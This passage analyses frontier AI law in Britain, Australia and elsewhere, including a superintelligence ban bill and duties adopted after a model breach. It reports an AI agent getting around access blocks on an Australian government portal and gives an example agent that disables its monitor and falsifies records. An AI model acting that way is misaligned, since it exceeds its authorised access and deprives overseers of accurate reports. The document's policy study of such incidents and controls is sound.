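A ban is meant to prevent loss of control by stopping anyone from building the dangerous system. Kazakhstan considered banning fully autonomous systems but dropped the idea before its law passed. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI promotes a bill against superintelligence, usually meaning AI far more capable than humans. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Parliament's version may differ in detail from ControlAI's full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

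The British draft defines superintelligence by whether a system could defeat the state, rather than by how intelligent it is. It covers a system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The EU's Code focuses instead on whether people can still control a model.

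Intentionally or recklessly developing such a system would be a crime, and so would intentionally deploying or operating one. Individuals could face life imprisonment, and companies could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Prosecutors would struggle to prove that an unfinished system could defeat the army, so the draft also regulates what it calls precursors. These include four abilities that a system can use without meaningful human direction: carrying out cyberattacks, harmfully manipulating people, acquiring financial resources, and developing dangerous technology. Work designed to materially improve one of these abilities counts as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. On a plain reading, a British company would commit the main offence if it trained an AI to find and exploit software flaws on its own, even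 if the aim was to let banks fix them.

Automated AI research would be a separate crime with the same penalties. The draft defines it as research in which an AI system determines or materially influences the aims or methods without a person's advance approval at each material stage. A laboratory in London could perhaps continue using AI systems this way if an employee approved each stage in advance. But the draft doesn't specify how large a stage can be, and an employee who approved 500 experiments with one signature would have no real control over them.

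The draft has no FLOP threshold, although it would make the government monitor computing power. Designated suppliers would have to record who received it, how much they received and, if known, why. The government would also get strong powers over developers:

- inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without the company watching or keeping the results;
- a suspension notice could stop an activity if the government reasonably believed that a breach had occurred or was likely, and that continuing risked contributing to superintelligence;
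- an emergency direction could restrict an activity for up to six months, renewably, even if nobody had broken the law.

Secret tests are a particularly good idea because a company can't train its model to pass a test it has never seen. The emergency direction is the closest any of these texts comes to a power to stop a model before it escapes. It would apply when one of the four skills reached or approached a level that posed a material risk to national security.

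The offences cover only activities carried out in the United Kingdom, although they can apply to a person who directs such work from abroad. A foreign laboratory could still build the same system in its own country. The draft therefore requires the government to seek an international ban, but such a ban depends on the United States and China agreeing to it.

More than 70 MPs and peers from several parties, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill in a letter of 11 September (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They also wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The government refused, saying the bill was not the right approach.

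The refusal matters more than the signatures, which come from about one in twenty members of the two Houses. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short case for a new law. Bills introduced this way rarely pass unless the government gives them time. The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first main debate on a bill, for 13 November.

### Can a law define loss of control?

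How precise the definition needs to be depends on how the law uses it. The EU Code's definition is precise enough for risk assessment, because a developer can test whether a model resists shutdown or evades oversight without deciding exactly where loss of control begins. A broad definition also encourages developers to look for problems that the drafters didn't foresee.

Reporting is harder because someone has to decide whether a particular event counts, and SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent misreads an instruction and cancels an urgent appointment, and the patient's condition worsens. The agent acted against its user's wishes, but staff could have stopped it in seconds if they had noticed. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this is a loss of control under SB 53, but it looks like an ordinary malfunction under the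 Code's definition because nobody lost the ability to shut the model down.

Once thousands of people have copies of a model with freely downloadable weights, the developer can't shut them all down. If control means the developer's control, every such release is a loss of control, which would make the term useless. If it means control by whoever runs each copy, the release isn't a loss of control, but nobody is responsible for stopping all the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. California's phrase "developer or user" doesn't specify which of them must have control.

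The Code defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, including behaviour that evades oversight. An investigator can therefore compare a model's reports with its actions, and needn't know what, if anything, the model intended. The word "systematically" is a drawback for incident reports, though, because a single false record could be important.

A legislature could largely avoid these arguments by listing the events that companies must report. The list could cover any case in which a model, outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour, switches off required monitoring, copies its weights without permission, keeps working after an order to stop, or gives false information about its own actions. Engineers can usually tell from computer records whether one of these events has happened. The list would miss some new kinds of failure, so it would need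 a general clause and regular updates. But companies would have much less room to decide that an incident didn't count.

Criminal law needs the most precision, and the British draft isn't precise enough. A researcher who could face life imprisonment should be able to tell in advance whether a project is legal. Under the draft, that could depend on whether an expert would consider an improvement in a model's hacking skill "meaningful". Regulations could add tests and thresholds, but the draft treats these only as evidence, so a researcher who stayed below every threshold still couldn't be sure the project was legal.

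## Planned powers over frontier developers in Australia and Britain

A legislature that puts a compute threshold in a statute has to amend the statute whenever the number goes out of date. A government can avoid this by describing frontier developers in general terms, giving a regulator powers over them and settling the exact scope later. Australia plans to do this in a law on AI standards, but had no bill text as of November 2026. The British government has proposed something similar in a new clause for a cybersecurity bill, which was still before Parliament in late October.

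### Australia's two reversals

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for AI. Its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high risk settings* argued that the country needed a modern regulatory system and noted that other governments were already writing preventative rules. The guardrails would have applied to developers and to organisations that used AI, according to *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary by a group that responded to the consultation. The group also noted that the proposals paper discussed loss of control and accidents involving AI agents, well before an agent caused trouble in Australia.

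The government then moved away from mandatory guardrails. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises it on economic policy, recommended against them and preferred existing laws that apply to any technology, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The national AI plan of December 2025 also kept established laws as the foundation and added an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test new systems, according to its section *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

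Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course again in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. He and two ministers announced in a press release that the government would write a set of Australian Standards for AI (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, *AI in Australia's interests*). According to his party's copy of the announcement, legislation was expected early in 2027. At first the standards had little to do with dangerous models. The law firm Lander & Rogers wrote that the standards would, at a minimum, cover the power and water use of data centres and the use of Australian copyright material to train AI.

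Frontier safety entered Australian policy through a consultation paper in September, which proposed standards for data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for frontier AI training, including incident reporting (Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*). The government could easily enforce conditions on training in Australia because it can inspect buildings on its own territory. But those conditions would not apply to a model trained in the United States, and an American company's agent caused the next change of policy.

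### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around the blocks on an Australian government website and reached non-public files. The site, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, holds data on the country's public health insurance scheme. Ministers said the model obtained no personal details and that the data it reached was aggregated and is now public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

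OpenAI told the government about three months after the breach, in an email to a generic public inbox (So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable". His deputy, Richard Marles, thought the effect on government systems was minor but objected to both the access and the late report.

The frontier laws in other countries would probably not have required a report either. The incident seems to fit none of the categories in California's SB 53, or in the New York law that copied them, because nobody was hurt and the model got around somebody else's website instead of deceiving its own developer. South Korea's draft notice probably wouldn't cover a breach that did so little damage. Vietnam's law is the most likely of these to apply because it also covers events that pose a risk of significant harm to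 cybersecurity, though a company could argue that aggregated statistics are not significant.

A short reporting deadline is also of limited use unless the developer monitors its agents well. The deadline usually runs from when a company learns of an incident, so a company that takes eleven weeks to notice a breach can still meet a 72-hour deadline.

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review in September and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that Albanese had accepted all of them. However, accepting some of the most important recommendations only commits the government to considering a measure. These measures include mandatory, time-limited reporting by AI companies of misaligned behaviour (roughly, an AI acting against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents, and criminal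 penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

The review also suggested examining a "failure to prevent" offence, like the one Australia already has for foreign bribery. Prosecutors must show that a crime was committed on a company's behalf, but not that its managers ordered or knew about it. The company then has to prove that it had adequate measures to prevent the crime. The model suits AI agents fairly well, because an agent can't be guilty of a crime and its developer rarely intends the harm. But existing offences require a person to have committed the underlying crime, so legislators would have to decide what an agent must have done instead.

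### The six duties

On the day it published the review, the government announced six duties for frontier AI companies. They must:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models;
3. allow independent evaluation of their models;
4. notify the government rapidly of significant incidents;
5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks, which cover governance, risk management and transparency;
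6. update their practices as the standards change with the technology.

The second and fifth duties resemble California's. The third goes further than SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. The sixth is the most unusual because companies would have to comply with standards that haven't been written yet. This would keep the law current without a new vote in parliament, but it would also make this duty the hardest for companies to plan for.

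A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties and work with the AI Safety Institute on technical questions, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, written for a privacy professionals' association. The article describes the regulator as already established, but parliament must first pass the law that creates it.

According to EconoTimes, the government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. The definition sets no threshold for FLOP, revenue or number of users. Any reasonable reading would include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it's unclear whether the fifth-best or the fifteenth-best developer is also covered. It's also unclear whether a covered company's duties apply to all its models or only to its strongest.

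Several other points are open:

- the size of the penalties, which the government calls "significant";
- the number of hours or days that "rapidly" means;
- which incidents a company must report;
- whether evaluators would see a model before its release;
- whether the regulator could stop a model or only punish the company.

The incident rule may matter most, given how the plan came about. So describes the rule as covering cybersecurity incidents, while *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) refers to significant incidents in general. In the earlier example, an agent switched off the program that monitored it and then falsified the records, without anything leaving the company's network. Under a rule limited to cybersecurity, the company could call this an internal fault and not report it. The review's wording, which includes misaligned behaviour, would cover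 it much more clearly.

The government plans to put the duties in the same legislation as the standards for data centres and copyright. It wants the legislation in early 2027 but has not given a date for introducing the bill. Combining the subjects means that an argument about water use or musicians' royalties could delay AI safety rules that few members of parliament oppose. A joint committee of both houses was due to report on AI by 30 November. OpenAI has promised to work with the government on the drafting.

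### Britain's clause in a cybersecurity bill

The British government has no general AI bill, but when AI agents began to break into public systems, it already had a suitable bill under way, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the country's only cross-sector cybersecurity regulations, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The House of Commons finished its main work on the bill on 16 June 2026 and sent it to the House of Lords.

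Some members of both Houses wanted the bill to do more about AI. An earlier amendment, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed "last-resort" powers for ministers and regular reports on possible AI emergencies, including systems that "escape human oversight". In September peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, which the press described as an AI kill switch (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Sobel's separate bill, introduced the same month, would ban superintelligence.

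On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their technology. He also promised a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and said he would consider how the cybersecurity bill could better protect essential services (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government tabled its new clause a week later.

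According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Ministers would set the details later in secondary legislation (rules made under powers in an act), after consulting industry. Parliament can usually accept or reject such rules but can't amend them, so members who vote for the clause have limited control over what it will eventually require.

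*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece in the magazine UnHerd, describes the powers as very broad. The government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and impose sanctions on any that refused. These powers are investigative and fall well short of the kill switch that peers had asked for.

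A developer could come under the clause as a "critical supplier" to an essential service. Suppose a British energy company uses Model C, the earlier example trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to decide which power lines to repair first. On Smith's reading, both Model C and its developer could fall within the bill, even if the developer had no office in Britain. The same could happen if the energy company built its own software on a downloaded open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can copy), although the developer might not know the company existed.

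On this reading, the clause is closer to a use tier than to a model tier. A mediocre model that helps run the electricity grid could bring its developer within the rules, while a far stronger one that only writes advertising copy might not. An unreleased model has no customers, so it is hard to see how it could make its developer a critical supplier. Australia's definition, which starts from how advanced the developer's models are, would handle unreleased models better.

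Smith mainly objects to the procedure. The government added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. Her objection is strong even for people who support the powers, because the Lords had been working on the bill since June and a clause that could reach every major AI developer deserved more than a week of attention. Because the bill started in the Commons, the Commons must also agree to anything the Lords add before the bill can become law.

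### Ten gaps in British law

A Commons committee went much further than the government. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's protection against the risks of frontier AI. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats. The committee can't make law, but its Labour majority makes the report harder for a Labour government to dismiss as opposition politics.

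The committee bases its case on economic growth as much as on danger. It argues that Britain will benefit from AI only if people and firms adopt it widely, which they won't do if they don't trust it. The report says that agents have damaged this trust by breaking out of test environments, accessing government systems and bypassing safeguards.

The table sets the committee's ten gaps beside rules elsewhere and Australia's plan.

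| Gap in British law | Nearest rule elsewhere | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of harms and acceptable risks | EU Code names four risks, but companies decide how much risk is acceptable | "Serious" risks, not yet defined |
| Legal power to get access to models | European Commission can evaluate models | Companies must allow independent evaluation |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Illinois requires yearly outside audits from 2028 | Independent evaluation |
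| Controls on internal use, training and containment | California's frameworks must cover internal use | Security controls during development |
| Safety evidence before release | EU Code requires a report before a model goes on the market | Undecided |
| Mandatory incident reporting | California, New York and Illinois | Yes, deadline undecided |
| Power to stop | South Korea can suspend a service that threatens safety | Undecided |
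| Safeguards for irreversible release | EU ends its open-source exemption for models with systemic risk | None announced |
| Liability and redress | Weak in California, where only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties | Possible criminal offence, separate from the six duties |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California bans retaliation against safety staff | None announced |

No law in the table fills all ten gaps. Australia's plan clearly addresses about half of them, though mostly in a few words each.

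The AI Security Institute, the British body that tests advanced models, has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan's statement. That is nearly three times the staff of the European Commission's evaluation unit when its powers took effect. But Britain has less power than the EU to make developers submit to tests, because the institute has no legal right to see a model and depends on companies agreeing to cooperate. The October clause could correct some of this, at least for developers that supply essential services.

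The committee lists the power to stop a model separately from safeguards for irreversible release, but they belong together because an order to the developer achieves very little once the weights are public. For the power to work on open-weight models, a country has to be able to use it before release, so it also needs safety evidence by then.

After describing the gaps, the committee devotes a chapter to what it calls a "prevention of harm approach". By convention the government replies to a committee's report within two months, so a response is due around 18 January 2027. The government's earlier comments don't suggest much enthusiasm for a separate statute. At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

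### Does a broad definition work better than a number?

The best argument for Australia's approach is that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Australia's definition would cover Anthropic as long as its models were among the most advanced, even if the company halved its training compute next year. It could also cover a developer that reached the frontier by distilling someone else's model. It would stop covering developers that fell behind, so the regulator would avoid the long list of outdated models that the EU may accumulate.

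The uncertainty mainly hurts companies that are close to being covered. A start-up with 60 employees might train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that ranks sixth on one well-known benchmark and twentieth on another. In California, it could confirm with one multiplication that it has no duties under SB 53. In Australia, it would have to guess whether a regulator would consider its model one of the most advanced, and its status could change because a competitor released something better. If it guessed wrong, it could face a "significant" penalty. Vietnam's short-lived class for "large" systems had the same problem.

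Broad terms also move decisions from parliament to officials. The same wording could let a cautious regulator cover three companies or an ambitious one cover thirty. Companies will lobby the regulator instead of legislators, in meetings the public doesn't see.

Australia could keep most of the flexibility and remove most of the uncertainty by imposing duties on a company only after the regulator has notified it in writing, with a few months to comply. The regulator would then have to find the companies, which is manageable for well-known laboratories, but it might miss secretive ones. To find those, the law could add a low compute threshold, say 10²⁵ FLOP, that triggered only a duty to tell the regulator that the model exists. This would be close to the EU's combination of a presumption and designation, but with lighter consequences for crossing the threshold.

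### Developers abroad

Nearly all the companies these powers are meant for are foreign. Merchant's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* argues that only the United States and China develop frontier AI, and that Australia has not faced up to its dependence on American models. Britain is in much the same position. A regulator in Canberra can write to a laboratory in San Francisco but can't search it, and an American court may not enforce an Australian penalty.

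That leaves market access as the main source of pressure, and both governments and developers can apply it. A developer with worldwide revenue of $50 billion might earn 2% of that, or $1 billion, in Australia. If Australia adopted the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, the developer could face a fine of $1.5 billion, more than it earns in Australia in a year. It might leave, and Australian hospitals, banks and cybersecurity teams would lose the model. A fine of $10 million, however, would be 1% of its Australian revenue and easy to absorb. The EU has a better bargaining position because its market is much larger.

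Critics of the British clause fear that companies will withhold their models. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU has binding rules for frontier models and Britain has none, yet the gap between them is only four percentage points. The EU's rules may account for part of that gap, but Britain's 7% must have other causes, such as privacy law or a company's decision to launch at home first. The figures therefore justify some caution about heavy duties but little fear of a power to inspect.

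Controlling market access gives a government no leverage over a company that doesn't want to sell there. Albanese's standards cover frontier companies operating in Australia, but an agent can reach an Australian website from anywhere. If a foreign laboratory with no Australian customers had run the agent in June, the agent could have entered the Medicare portal just as easily, and the laboratory would have had no obligations to the new regulator. A "failure to prevent" offence could cover such a company if parliament extended it abroad, but prosecutors would still need a way to bring the company or its managers before a court.

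According to So, Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thinks the regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the frontier AI supply chain. She wants companies to train models in Australia, which would give them local operations that the government could inspect and that they would not want to lose. But she names copyright licensing as the main barrier, and the government has promised that no company may train on Australian creative works without the creator's consent (Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*). The copyright standard may therefore deter companies from building the data centres that would make the safety standard easier to enforce.

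Britain's route through critical suppliers has one practical advantage, because the energy company in the example is in Britain, can't leave and already answers to a regulator. If Model C's developer refuses an inspection, British authorities could put pressure on the energy company to use another model, and the developer would lose a customer without any foreign court's involvement. This works much better for a hosted model than for downloaded weights, whose developer may earn nothing from the customer.

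Cooperation between governments would help most. Telecompaper reports that the British government's proposals for the bill would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). British officials could still compare what an American laboratory tells them with what it tells the American or Australian government, if those governments share it, but they could not check a Chinese laboratory's statements this way.

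## Why countries adopt or omit these provisions

Governments that set a compute threshold eventually have to explain the number, as South Korea did when it cited American regulation for its 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Governments don't have to explain why they omit one, so the reasons must be inferred from the rest of the law or from ministers' statements about the law's purpose, or else guessed.

### Japan, Taiwan and India

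Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 mostly organises the government's own work on AI. It creates an AI Strategy Headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national AI plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. Companies must cooperate with the government's policies, but the Act contains no fines. When someone uses AI in a way that violates people's rights, Article 16 lets the government analyse the case and give companies guidance and advice. If Model C from the earlier examples escaped its developer's control in Japan, the government could study what happened and recommend a fix, but the Act would not let it order the developer to switch the model off.

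According to the Cabinet Office's summary, Japan passed the Act because it lags in developing and using AI and because many Japanese people feel uneasy about the technology. The government wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and it leaves punishment to existing criminal and sector laws. Extra duties for the largest models would do little to make AI easier to develop or use, although they might reduce public unease.

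Taiwan's AI Basic Act, which the legislature passed in December 2025, is also addressed mainly to the state. It sets out seven principles, including human autonomy, safety and accountability. The Ministry of Digital Affairs must write a risk classification in line with international practice, which other ministries can use to make rules for their own sectors. The classification could in theory include a tier for powerful models, but working sector by sector makes tiers based on how AI is used more likely. The government's 2024 draft exempted research and development from the planned liability rules until somebody put the AI to use, which suggests its drafters were thinking about finished products.

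India has no AI statute. Its AI Governance Guidelines, published by the electronics and IT ministry in November 2025, list loss of control among AI's risks and recommend a national database of AI incidents, a safety institute and a coordinating group of officials. They create no duties for developers. The guidelines conclude that India doesn't need a separate AI law for now because existing laws cover many of the risks, and one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". In February 2026 the government did make binding rules on labelling synthetic media. It was evidently willing to regulate AI when the harm was familiar and it could amend existing rules for online platforms.

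### Six explanations

Three of the six explanations in the table are reasons to adopt special rules for powerful models: having frontier developers at home, copying the EU, and reacting to incidents. The other three are reasons to omit them. "Documents" means that an official text or a minister's statement supports the explanation in the case that fits it. "Inference" means that only timing, resemblance or circumstance supports it.

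| Explanation | A case that fits | A case that doesn't | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers at home | California | China | Inference |
| Copying the EU | Vietnam's draft of October 2025 | California | Documents for the resemblance, inference for the motive |
| Industrial promotion | Japan | South Korea | Documents |
| Fear of losing access to new models | Britain | Australia | Documents |
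| American trade pressure | Britain in 2025, tentatively | Canada | Press report and inference |
| Reaction to incidents | Australia | Britain after a cyberattack in November 2026 | Documents |

California can enforce a frontier law more easily than most places because several leading developers have their headquarters there. But China is home to the developers of the best open-weight models and has no compute threshold or model tier. The US federal government can regulate the same developers as California, and it has no frontier statute either. A government with developers at home has the power to regulate them, but it also has a national industry to protect and foreign competitors it wants to beat. A speaker in a House of Lords debate in June attributed this reluctance to regulate to the United States' fear of falling behind China and Britain's fear of impeding growth (Parallel Parliament,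 2026).

Industrial promotion is the best-documented reason for omitting these provisions, since the Japanese and Indian governments both stated it openly. It can't be a sufficient reason, because South Korea's Act also promotes the industry and still has a compute threshold. That threshold probably covers only a few foreign models, so it places little burden on South Korean industry, whereas a threshold of 10²³ FLOP would have been a much harder choice.

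Timing may matter as much as any of the six factors. According to CSIS, many policymakers prioritized safety in 2023, but international meetings then turned to sovereignty, investment and adoption. The EU agreed on its threshold in 2023. Japan, Taiwan and Vietnam passed their laws in 2025, when ministers had far less need to justify leaving out duties on frontier AI.

### How far the EU's rules have spread

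The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond its borders. Other countries may copy the rules into their own laws, or companies may apply them worldwide because running two versions of a product costs more than running one. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected the AI Act to have both effects, at least in part.

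South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil have so far followed the EU more closely on risky uses of AI than on frontier models. All three have or propose a class of high-risk or high-impact uses. But Vietnam removed the model tier it had closely based on the EU's, Brazil's pending bill has no compute threshold, and South Korea took the number for its compute threshold from the United States. One possible reason is that a ministry of health or transport already knows how to regulate a use, whereas few governments have anyone who can evaluate a frontier model.

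The second way is probably more important. A developer that tests a model and adds safeguards to meet the EU's Code of Practice will usually sell the same model in India, so Indian users get some of the benefit without an Indian law. This gives other governments a reason to leave out frontier rules and may partly explain why copying has been so rare, though no official text in these cases gives that reason.

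Information reaches other countries much less readily than safeguards do. Signatories of the Code send their safety and serious incident reports to the AI Office in Brussels. The Indian government has no right to see these reports, and signatories don't have to tell it anything.

Europe's influence also depends on developers wanting to sell there. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) describes several possible futures. In one, developers of open-source models gradually adopt more responsible release practices, which Europe shapes through trade leverage and the appeal of its market. This scenario is less plausible for a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe.

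### American pressure and incidents

The Trump administration openly opposes foreign rules that burden American technology companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. At the United Nations in September 2026 he said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Such pressure can change digital policy. Canada, for example, dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

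There is little evidence that US pressure has influenced frontier AI rules. The strongest is a February 2025 Guardian report, citing unnamed Labour sources, that British ministers had delayed an AI bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. Canada and South Korea don't fit this explanation. Canada's AI bill died two weeks before Trump took office, and South Korea's Act took effect on schedule in January 2026 even though the country depends heavily on trade with the United States. However, the explanation is unusually hard to rule out because a government that gave in to a threat would have little reason to say so.

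Incidents explain Australia's change of course well, because the government announced its six duties together with the review that followed the Medicare breach. Britain had a more disruptive incident on 27 November 2026, when an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take online services down. Three days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). He still didn't promise an AI bill, and his business secretary rejected one within ten days of the attack.

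Differences between the two incidents may explain some of this. A developer's own agent got into the Australian portal, so regulating developers was an obvious response. British investigators were examining an attack by people using AI tools, and better defences were at least as natural a response as regulating developers. Burnham ordered a review of every department's defences.

### Britain's promise of binding rules

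Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Weeks after winning the election, the party set out its legislative programme in the King's Speech of July 2024 and promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as Jones notes. *The King's Speech 2026* lists 27 bills, one of them a draft, and none is about AI. They include the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and a bill to reduce unnecessary regulation.

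Narayan, the AI minister, defended Britain's lack of a law to MPs on 8 July 2026. In the transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States gets access to test models before release through a statute. He also said Britain is the only country outside the United States that tests the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and attributed this access to the skills of the AI Security Institute. He didn't rule out a statute, but argued that any change had to be judged by whether it would preserve the access.

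Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, replied that the access was worse than it sounded. He said the institute had been unable to verify the safeguards in the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time. Narayan disputed this and offered the committee more detail. But he also called Britain's access "very tenuous" and conceded that Britain couldn't block a model's release, whatever the test results.

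Pressure for a law grew in the autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, described the existing law as "patchy and confused" and called for the companies that create AI systems to bear more responsibility. The government replied on 20 November, emphasising the role of existing regulators.

Burnham, who had become prime minister over the summer, took the risks more seriously in public than his predecessor had. On 30 November he read MPs a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He then proposed four principles:

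1. people should control AI at every level and be able to intervene;
2. developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly;
3. independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories;
4. AI should serve good purposes.

The first three correspond to gaps that the Commons business committee had identified in British law. But Burnham wants them in an international agreement first. His "Manchester Compact" would go to the G20 summit in November 2027, and he indicated that common principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He acknowledged that governments might need to start on safeguards before the summit. The British government has set no timetable for an AI bill.

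There is a good argument for seeking international agreement first. A British law can't stop a laboratory in California or Beijing from building a dangerous system, and companies would find one set of rules easier to follow than twenty. But G20 declarations don't bind companies, so Britain would probably need a statute to enforce the compact even if every member signed it. The president of the United States, a G20 member, has said he will resist limits on AI. If Britain waits for an agreement that never comes, it will have no law. Drafting a bill during 2027 would take few resources and give the government a fallback. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly treats domestic legislation and an international convention as parts of one strategy.

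### Would a British law cost access to models?

On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a blunter reason for having no law. He told the BBC that Britain would be in difficulty if it took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release and said that no country could pass such a law on its own. Officials also worried that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models.

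South Korea passed a frontier law alone, and so did California, a US state, so the claim about single countries is wrong if taken literally. Reynolds presumably meant that such a law wouldn't work or would cost too much, which depends on whether developers actually keep models out of countries whose laws they dislike.

The best evidence comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which analyses 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Critics of the cybersecurity clause have cited its finding that 7% of releases were late or missing in Britain, which is about 26 models in eight years. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 British and European cases mainly to regulation, so developers do withhold models because of laws. In 2024, for example, Meta said it would withhold from the EU a Llama model that handles images as well as text,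 because it found regulation there too unpredictable.

However, the law in question was usually data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed or blocked a release. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index at the time. The EU waited once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, but European developers could use the model through its API from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, when the EU's duties for frontier models already applied, neither market missed a public release.

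GovAI's data end before the European Commission could fine anyone under those duties, so companies may still change their behavior. But so far there is no clear case of a developer withholding a model because of a compute threshold or a frontier safety duty. If Reynolds's fear were well founded, such cases should have appeared first in the EU, where the fines are much larger.

In the clearest recent case of lost access, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June 2026, days after releasing Fable widely, because the US government had ordered it to prevent foreign nationals from using them (ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026)). Foreign regulation played no part, and Britain lost access even though it had no frontier AI law at the time. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes access to frontier AI as increasingly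 a matter of national security. Omitting a law does not protect Britain against this kind of loss, unless ministers believe that Washington would punish a country for regulating American companies, which is the same as the trade-pressure explanation.

South Korea drew a different lesson from the same episode. In August, Ha Jung-woo of its National AI Strategy Committee cited the risk of new export controls as a reason to build frontier models at home (Nam 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). South Korea has a compute threshold even though it fears losing access to foreign models. Australia depends on American models about as much as Britain does, yet it plans binding duties. Fear of losing access explains what British ministers say, but it doesn't force a country to omit these provisions.

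Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, answered Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right as a matter of law, and the EU shows that a large market can do this in practice. Britain has about 69 million people to the EU's 450 million, so it has much less bargaining power. But it wouldn't need much to get what developers already provide elsewhere. A company that has written a safety framework for the EU and California could give the British government a copy at the cost of a little legal work, and few companies would leave the British market to avoid that.

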